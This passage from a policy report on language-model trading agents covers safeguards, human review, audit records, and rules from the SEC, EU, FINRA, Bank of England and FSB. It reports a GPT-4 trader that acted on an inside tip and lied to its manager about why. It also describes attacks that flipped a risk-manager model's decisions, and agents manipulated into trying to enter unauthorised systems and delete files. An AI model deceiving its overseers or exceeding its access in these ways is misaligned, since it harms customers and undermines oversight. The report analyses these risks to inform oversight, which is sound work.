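| Language model A, 52 weeks | −30.6 | −16.6 | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| Language model B, 52 weeks | −10.3 | −8.9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

The limits reduced the drawdown in every row, but they usually lowered the return too. For model A, they lowered the return by 14 percentage points and the drawdown by less than two. When the study divided the five years into four overlapping two-year periods, the rule-based program had a larger drawdown with limits than without them in two of the periods. This may be because the limits also restricted how much the program could trade at each step, which can slow its exit from a falling market.

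Limits on single accounts don't stop agents from acting together either, although position limits and order freezes did make the crashes in the FARSIGHT simulation less severe. On the third day of the blockchain trial, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least 10 accounts sold the same coin within 10 minutes, but ordinary busy periods would produce many of these. If half of all the transactions were sales, each coin had about four sales every 10 minutes on average. All the agents also used the same model and the same basic prompt, in a market with only 12 coins.

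Some designs use a second language model as risk manager, which is not a hard limit. Ren and colleagues describe attacks on such a model that reversed its decision on at least 95% of the days when an attack was possible. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues found that a risk-manager model mostly repeated the trading model's decisions. It did not consistently improve returns or reduce risk, and they removed it from their later tests.

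### Who can review orders at machine speed?

Whether a person can approve every order depends mainly on how many agents that person oversees. In the blockchain trial, each account made about 86 transactions in three weeks, or four a day. An owner could review that many, though some would arrive at night. If the company had employed people to approve all 300,000 at one minute each, it would have needed 5,000 hours of work, or ten people working at all times, day and night, for three weeks.

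Orders also arrive in bursts, often when prices are moving fastest. In the trial's largest sell-off, agents placed 438 sell orders for one coin, typically less than ten seconds apart. One reviewer spending a minute on each would have needed more than seven hours, and by then the orders would have been based on old prices. Spending only a few seconds on each order would let a reviewer keep up, but leave time to check little more than its size.

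Even a reviewer with enough time may lack the right information, as with the agent that bought the same 100 shares five times. A reviewer who mainly sees the agent's own explanation is checking whether it sounds right. It would be more useful to show facts from the harness and the broker: the position after the trade, its share of the account, the possible loss, and the source of any news that prompted the trade.

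A firm can require human approval only for unusual orders. For example, the harness could let through purchases of up to 2% of the account and hold larger ones for approval. The limit would have to apply to the day's total, because an agent could otherwise split a large purchase into smaller ones, intentionally or not. The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. Letting the order go ahead would defeat the purpose of the check, but letting it expire means missing the trade. A missed purchase usually costs little, but missing a sale meant to limit a loss can be expensive, so sales that only reduce an existing position may need a different rule.

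We have to rely on this reasoning because there appears to be no published trial in which researchers planted bad orders among a trading agent's good ones and counted how many the reviewers stopped. Such a trial would be cheap to run, and it could also measure how reviewers' attention declines over a day and whether they do better with or without the agent's explanation.

### Does the agent give its real reasons?

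In the best-known demonstration that an agent may hide its reasons, researchers in 2023 had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure to perform and gave it an illegal inside tip. According to Ren and colleagues, the model traded on the tip in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason. The strongest instruction against illegal trading nearly eliminated such trades. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old and the situation was designed to tempt it.

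Newer evidence suggests that a model's explanations can mislead even when it has no intention to deceive. In a related project that Barton and colleagues describe, researchers rebuilt trading situations from the blockchain trial and swapped the coins' names while keeping the market data the same. Across 383 names and 18,560 model calls, the models chose coins named after animals more often than other coins. Yet their explanations made sensible arguments from the market data and gave no sign that the name had mattered. The pattern was similar in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models.

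Ren and colleagues cite a study of financial classification tasks in which the inputs that models named as important did not match the ones that drove their answers. They also describe an experiment with pricing agents in which honest reasoning did not ensure good conduct. The model whose reasoning best matched its behaviour still charged above the competitive price.

An agent's explanation can still reveal a mistake, such as when the agent writes that it sold because of a rule that doesn't exist. Barton and colleagues found the invented rules by having a model sort 4,900 samples of the agents' reasoning. But a sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that a trade was sound, because the model can produce one for almost any trade. A better test is to change one input at a time, such as a coin's name or a headline, and see whether the decision changes.

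### Records for later review

Such tests are possible only if the firm has recorded the model's inputs. For every call in the blockchain trial, the developers kept the user's settings, the full prompt, the model's answer, the result of the checks, the holdings and the final transaction. When the agents traded less than expected, the developers used these records to trace the problem to the position of one sentence in the prompt. A list of orders would not have revealed the cause.

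Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision: the inputs and their times, the stated reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded more than three. The agent must also be unable to change these records, because otherwise they are no more independent than its own account of the decision.

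Even with good records, reviewers may not be able to work out why an agent made a mistake. In more than 4,700 repeated runs of finance agents, the most capable models gave the same result on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time, so a reviewer who replays a decision once may get a different one. Smaller models were almost perfectly consistent, but only 20% to 42% accurate. Finding the source of an error is harder when several agents work together. In a test outside finance, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs and the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%.

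Records also help only after the first loss, by stopping the same fault from causing a second one, so they complement hard limits but do not replace them.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood's accounts for trading agents combine most of these safeguards in a consumer product. In its launch statement of May 27, Robinhood (2026) said customers could connect an outside AI agent to a separate account and the agent could trade only with the money they moved there. Customers get a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At first, the agents could trade only shares.

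The separate account is the strongest of these protections, because it limits what the agent can lose without relying on the agent's judgement. A connected agent can still read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and past orders, according to lawyers writing on LexBlog. Robinhood warns that the data leaves the broker's security systems and falls under the AI provider's terms once customers share it with that provider.

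According to LexBlog, Robinhood customers can review a trade before the agent makes it, or set the agent to trade without approval. Robinhood promised in its launch statement that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate", but the manual approval it described was for purchases with a credit card for agents that it launched the same day. If an agent trades without approval, the customer is notified after the money is spent. Disconnecting the agent prevents further trades, but the customer still owns whatever it bought.

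Under its terms, Robinhood treats the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and accepts no responsibility for losses that result from them. Its disclosures warn that customers could lose their entire investment, that agents can misread instructions or act on old information, and that their trading may be hard to stop in real time. These warnings closely match the failures seen in live trials and experiments, but they don't make those failures less likely.

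Robinhood also says that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Yet if a trade looks wrong, it offers to review what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Both can be true if the review happens only after a complaint or an alert, but customers shouldn't assume that anyone at the broker is watching their agent.

Robinhood has a financial interest in how much the agents trade. According to The Information, it charges no commission on shares and instead receives payments from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends customers' orders. It can therefore earn more from an agent that trades too often, even if the customer loses money. A cap on daily trades would address this problem, but the launch statement did not mention one.

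Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers, and more than 150,000 by September. The Information reports that many customers were experimenting, for example by having agents compete with each other or using them mainly for research. Robinhood had also added options, contracts whose price can move much faster than the underlying share's, and planned to add cryptocurrencies.

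Customers held more than $250 million in the accounts by late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. That is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, and an average of roughly $1,700 in each of the 150,000 accounts. Most customers are therefore probably risking modest sums, although a few accounts could be much larger than the average.

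According to the same transcript, customers can now trade through an agent inside Robinhood's own app, without connecting an outside tool such as Claude Code. The disclosures published in May describe third-party agents that customers choose and Robinhood does not control. That description is harder to apply to an agent Robinhood offers in its own app. People who would never have set up an outside agent may also be less prepared to supervise an agent.

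## What do financial regulators require, and what have they proposed?

No major regulator appears to have written binding rules specifically for language-model trading agents. Brokers and trading firms must already follow older rules on electronic trading, which require some of the hard limits best supported by evidence. Almost everything regulators have published about agents since late 2025 is either guidance, which a firm may adapt or decline, or an idea they are still studying.

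### Checks on every order

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which traders call the market access rule. The SEC adopted it in 2010, after some brokers had let customers send unchecked orders to exchanges. A broker with access to an exchange must run automatic checks that stop an order from reaching the exchange if it would push the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is unreasonable, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker must review the checks every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

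The SEC lets each broker set its own limits. An order for a million dollars' worth of shares from an account with $10,000 will fail any sensible check, but a mistaken order that the account has enough money to cover will usually pass. The check for duplicates can catch copies of an order sent within seconds of each other, but probably not an agent that buys 100 shares of the same stock every 15 minutes.

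Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, because its checks were inadequate. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician missed one of Knight's eight servers when the firm installed new order software. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so customers' orders switched it on again. The function should have stopped once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted the shares traded.

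The server therefore kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. Its systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

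Knight's server was no longer tracking its completed trades, much like the agent that keeps buying because its record shows no shares. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The market access rule was already in force, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The case is good evidence for limits, but it also shows that requiring them doesn't guarantee that firms will apply them.

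The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, go further. They took effect in January 2018 as part of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides, for example, whether to place an order, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. A language-model agent that places its own orders fits this definition. The table shows how some of RTS 6's requirements could help with such an agent.

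| RTS 6 requires a trading firm to | With a language-model agent, this could |
|---|---|
| Test an algorithm away from the live market, then start it with preset limits | Reveal that the model misreads its data before much money is at risk |
| Block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume | Stop an order with extra zeros |
| Switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades, until a named person restarts it | Stop an agent that keeps buying the same share |
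| Compare its records with those of brokers and exchanges, in real time where possible | Expose a hallucinated holding |
| Produce alerts within five seconds of a problem | Warn staff before the agent's next cycle |
| Be able to cancel all open orders at once (a kill switch) | Prevent further trades after a fault |

A kill switch cancels unfilled orders but doesn't sell what the agent already owns, so someone still has to decide what to do with a bad position.

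The testing requirement is harder to apply to a language model than to a fixed program. Because a model's decisions can vary from run to run, a firm has to repeat each test many times and estimate how often the model fails. RTS 6 also requires firms to test again after a substantial change, but a vendor may update a model without telling the firm. A firm can avoid that problem by renting a fixed version of the model, as long as the vendor offers it.

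On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to an algorithm that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. The hard block worked on everything it covered, but the warnings did not stop the trader from submitting the rest. This is only one case, and the trader was reviewing their own order, but it is a reason to doubt that people will catch an agent's bad orders by reading alerts.

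### Do these rules reach a customer's own agent?

When a customer's agent orders shares on an exchange through a US brokerage account, a broker has to check the order just as if the customer had typed it. But no rule requires anyone to test the agent first, monitor its trading or give it a kill switch. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, requires brokers' employees to pass an exam before they design trading algorithms, but customers need no qualification to write a prompt for their own agent.

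Many US retail orders never reach an exchange, because a trading firm fills them itself. The market access rule covers exchanges and similar trading systems, so it applies less directly to these orders. Brokers have their own reason to check that a customer can pay, but it doesn't extend to checking that the order makes sense.

In Europe, RTS 6 applies to investment firms, which normally don't include private individuals trading their own savings. Brokers must vet and monitor customers who have direct electronic access to an exchange, but customers who can't control the exact fraction of a second at which an order arrives don't count as having it. This excludes ordinary users of online brokers, even if a program places their orders. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading.

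Limits on borrowing protect these customers better, because they apply whether a person or an agent places the order. US investors can generally borrow no more than half the price of the shares they buy, which limits their initial leverage to two. The EU and the UK cap retail customers' leverage on contracts for difference, which pay out the change in an asset's price, at levels ranging from 30 for major currencies to 5 for single shares. Leverage caused much of the damage in Alpha Arena, so these caps may protect a customer with a bad agent more than any rule about algorithms would. However, the largest real-money trials of agents took place in cryptocurrency markets, where most of these rules don't apply.

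### FINRA's advice to brokers

FINRA has given brokers two rounds of advice on agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) states that the existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. For example, Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business, whatever software its staff use.

The report lists several ways in which agents could harm investors, firms or markets. An agent might act without human approval, exceed its authority, take steps that nobody can trace, misuse confidential data, lack specialist knowledge or pursue a badly designed reward. FINRA said firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. These are suggestions, so a broker doesn't break a rule by declining to adopt them. In January 2026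 FINRA asked its members how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

The next edition, published on December 7, 2026, is more concrete. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound hallucinated errors. Its suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

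A broker that followed the last suggestion strictly could not use a trading agent at all, which would prevent every failure that involves a bad order. The suggestion makes more sense for an assistant that summarises documents, because it has no reason to access an account. Summarising is the most common use of generative AI among FINRA's members. It is unclear how the suggestion would apply to accounts like Robinhood's, which exist so that a customer's agent can trade.

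The advice on records is easier to apply to trading. In the earlier report, FINRA suggested that firms store prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. A reviewer could use those records to rerun a decision with one input changed. But when the agent belongs to the customer, the customer or the AI vendor usually holds the prompts, and the broker sees only the orders.

### Who is responsible for an agent's trades?

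On June 23, 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster, asked SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agents and requested written answers by July 31. The SEC does not appear to have published any answers.

The members asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent removes any of a broker's duties, such as supervising trades, keeping records, protecting data and getting customers a good price, and whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order size. A US broker has to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade, but not when the customer chooses one alone. If an outside agent picks the trade, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation. That argument is weaker when the broker supplies the agent in its own app, as Robinhood now does.

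Another question is when a company that builds agents would have to register as an investment adviser. A 1940 law broadly defines an adviser as someone who is in the business of advising others about securities for pay. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it sells software and that customers decide how to use it. A company that charges for an agent built to pick shares to suit each customer looks much more like an adviser, and advisers owe their customers a duty of loyalty and care. General models that customers connect to their brokerage accounts with a few lines of instructions fall between these cases.

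The members also asked whether the SEC had studied herding among agents trained on similar data, or the risk that agents act on hallucinated, outdated or planted information. Finally, they asked whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

They urged the SEC to revive a rule it proposed in 2023 and withdrew in June 2025. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest when they use predictive technology to influence investors. Such a rule could apply if a broker designed its own agent to trade often because the broker earns money on each trade. It would do little about an outside agent that trades too often by mistake, since the broker has no influence over that agent's choices.

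SEC examiners may ask brokers about language-model agents before the SEC settles the issue. In October the SEC included "super intelligence threats" in its examination priorities for 2027, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). But the priorities only list what the SEC will examine and don't establish who has to pay for a mistake.

Suppose an agent mistakenly puts a customer's entire $10,000 into one company's shares, which then fall 30%. Who should bear the $3,000 loss depends on what caused the mistake. If the broker's software reported the wrong holdings, the customer has a reasonable claim against the broker. If the report was right and the model misread it, the customer bears the loss under terms like Robinhood's, and the developer's terms will probably exclude liability too. If someone planted a false headline, that person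 is to blame but may be impossible to find.

To make any of these claims, the customer needs to know what the agent read at that moment, but may have no record of it. US customers can generally take a dispute with a broker to FINRA's arbitration service, but an AI developer that isn't a FINRA member has no duty to take part. In the EU, a 2024 directive on defective products covers software but doesn't compensate for purely financial losses.

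### The Bank of England's proposals

The Bank of England's view of the danger has changed within a year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of its Financial Policy Committee told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank rejected the charge in April and pointed to its work on scenarios and simulations, including tests of herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could amplify market stress and collude.

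Sarah Breeden set out the Bank's most specific ideas in a June 30 speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as something for the Bank to explore, along with Project Logos, and did not propose a threshold or a date.

US exchanges already have market-wide circuit breakers. They stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pause gives buyers time to arrive and everyone time to check whether alarming news is true, which would help against a crash that began with a false headline.

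The prospect of a halt can also make investors sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced halts for falls of 5% and 7%, and its markets reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. Regulators dropped the system within a week. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from trading. Agents that know the thresholds could learn to do the same.

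In Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, freezing the agents' orders after a sharp one-minute fall worked much better than the ordinary exchange pause, which the false headline never triggered. Their results support quickly halting agents' orders more than halting everyone's. But an exchange can't halt only the agents' orders unless it knows which ones are theirs. EU trading firms have to identify the algorithm behind their own trades, but nobody has to label an order from a customer's home-made agent or name the model behind it.

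Breeden also raised the idea of building public policy objectives into agents' goals, such as avoiding selling quickly in a falling market. This could reduce herding if most agents had the same goal. But an owner whose agent holds back while others sell may lose money, and would then have a good reason to remove the instruction. The Federal Reserve experiment in which models herded once they knew how to maximise profit suggests that the owner's interest does conflict with the public objective. A goal written in a prompt is also much less reliable than a limit in software.

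Breeden doubted that people could approve every step an agent takes. The bursts of sell orders in the blockchain trial support that doubt, but the owner of an agent that trades four times a day could still review each order. Breeden also said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient.

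Breeden discussed liability mainly in connection with payments. If an agent books the wrong holiday or pays a fraudster, regulators and the industry still have to settle how the user gave consent, who resolves the dispute and who bears the loss. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt. A trading agent raises the same questions, but they are harder to settle because a trade may lose money even if the agent made no mistake.

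The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting agents. It links these developments mainly to cyberattacks, operational failures and the financial system's reliance on shared technology providers. If thousands of agents run on one vendor's model, an outage could leave them all unable to manage their positions at the same time.

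### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities around the world, published final guidance on AI on October 15, 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 practices. Four are about managing the whole organisation, such as deciding who is accountable for AI. The other eight are about particular systems and cover risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, security and outside suppliers.

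All 12 of the FSB's sound practices are voluntary, but Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, expect them to influence how national supervisors treat firms. A supervisor could question a bank that ignores them, even if the bank has broken no rule.

The practice on human oversight is the most relevant to trading. The draft version, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in June, describes six forms of it. Applied to a trading agent, they would look like this:

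| Form of oversight | With a trading agent |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every order |
| AI-in-the-loop | Another AI system watches the agent and alerts a person |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when something looks wrong |
| Human-in-command | A person sets the agent's limits, and it trades within them |
| Kill switch | A person can stop the agent or reduce what it may do |
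| Contestability | Someone affected by a decision can challenge it |

The draft favours human-in-command for highly autonomous agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make an error at any of them, so people can't review every step as the number of agents grows. Evidence from trading supports the draft's choice, provided that software outside the model enforces the limits.

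Two of the other forms have weaknesses that matter for trading. The FSB's example of when a person should step in is a low confidence score. But a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how well it trades, so this trigger could miss the most dangerous orders. Position size or the loss so far would be a safer trigger because the harness can measure both. AI-in-the-loop helps only if the second system fails in different situations from the first. In one experiment described earlier, a risk-manager model mostly repeated the trading model's decisions.

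For agents that handle money, the draft suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, that agents have no direct access to payment systems, and that every transaction is recorded. A block on direct payments would have stopped Lobstar Wilde. The draft also recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and testing them by trying to make them break their rules. DIGIT describes a case study in the final report in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent attempted to delete data files.

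The draft advises firms to look for "rubber-stamping", where reviewers approve whatever an agent recommends. Approval rates alone can't show whether this is happening, because a reviewer who approves 99% of orders may be careless or may be reviewing a very good agent. To tell which, the firm also has to know how many of the orders were bad.

The FSB changed its advice on agents between June and October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final guidance recommends closer oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers that require an agent to seek human approval. It also drops a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

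The change is justified. A manager can expect an employee's explanation for an order to have some connection with the real reason, but a model's explanation may have none. Models that chose coins with animal names, for example, explained those choices with sensible arguments about market data. The threat of dismissal also has little effect on a program. Some controls designed for staff still work on agents, such as a limit on how much each one may trade and a rule that nobody approves their own orders.

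### Do agents need rules of their own?

FINRA holds that technology-neutral rules can deal with agents, as the Bank of England did until recently. An order for a million shares does the same damage whether it comes from a person, an older program or a language model, and the same check stops it. Rules about results also last longer than rules about a technology. A rule written for the agents of 2024 might have required a person to approve every action, which would already be impractical for a firm with thousands of agents. A rule limited to language models would also miss other trading programs that make the same mistakes.

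Large firms prefer this approach. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it strongly supports "outcomes-focused, risk-based, and proportionate" practices. Such firms have a financial reason for this preference, since they would bear the cost of new rules, but they can also point out that few agents yet trade without supervision. In the Bank of England's survey, only about two of 105 firms had broadly autonomous agents for any purpose. No known crash in a major market began with language-model agents.

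One argument for new rules is that existing ones assume a regulated firm designs, runs and is responsible for the program. With a retail agent, a vendor supplies the model, the customer writes the strategy and the broker passes on the orders. Each can say that someone else made the important decision, and financial regulators supervise only the broker. Another argument is that existing rules apply to one firm or account at a time, but many agents can together cause a crash even if each stays within its limits.

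Critics also doubt that regulators can safely wait for evidence of harm. Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for agents within a few months of launching them, while the SEC's 2023 proposal was discussed for almost two years and never became a rule. But hasty rules could protect large firms from competition or push customers towards unregulated platforms with fewer safeguards.

The two sides are mostly right about different failures. A special rule for agents would add little to the checks that brokers already run for oversized orders and excessive borrowing. The existing rules do have gaps on responsibility and shared behaviour, but regulators could close some of them without mentioning language models. For example, they could require brokers to offer a daily loss limit and an immediate stop for any account in which a program trades without approval, which would also cover a customer's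 own agent.

### Matching the measures to the failures

| Failure | Main measure against it | Status | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order far too large for the account | Price, size and credit checks | Binding | A wrong order that the account can afford |
| Repeated orders based on a false record | Limits on repeated trades, and comparison with brokers' records | Binding on EU trading firms | A customer's own agent |
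| Heavy losses on borrowed money | Caps on leverage | Binding for many retail products | Much of the cryptocurrency market |
| Payments or trades that the owner never wanted | Narrow permissions, and approval above a set value | Guidance | Small amounts that add up |
| False news and hidden instructions | Checks on data, and simulated attacks | Guidance | A false report that nobody has yet denied |
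| An explanation that hides the real cause | Logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | Guidance | Causes that reviewers don't think to test |
| Many agents selling at once | Exchange pauses; possibly halts aimed at AI | Pauses binding, AI halts only an idea | A fall too gradual to set off the pause |

None of these measures prevents an unskilled agent from losing money slowly within its limits. Nor do they address an agent that correctly identifies an overpriced share, predicts that other investors will soon agree and sells it short with money it can't afford to lose. A cap on leverage reduces the loss but doesn't improve the agent's judgement.

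Regulators may decide not to act on these losses, since they generally let people make bad trades with their own money without a licence. But customers may reasonably expect more from a product sold as an expert trader than from their own guesses. Regulators could inform customers without restricting them by requiring sellers to publish the after-fee results of all their agents alongside those of an index fund. If sellers could choose which agents or months to report, they could comply and still mislead people.

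Another regulatory gap is collusion without an agreement. Competition law in the US and the EU mainly punishes firms that agree to limit competition, so two agents that independently learn to trade less aggressively may not break any rule, even if other investors pay more. Tran and Yu's test could help a regulator find out whether agents punish a rival for competing, but the regulator would need a copy of the agents to run it.

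The hardest failure to supervise may be when many accounts depend on one model. Brokers know what each account trades but often not which model chose the trades, while AI vendors know how heavily customers use a model but not what shares they own. A regulator could ask brokers to record the model when a customer connects an agent, but the customer could switch to another the next day. More reliable figures would require vendors and brokers to combine their data, and whoever held the combined data could see many people's finances in detail.
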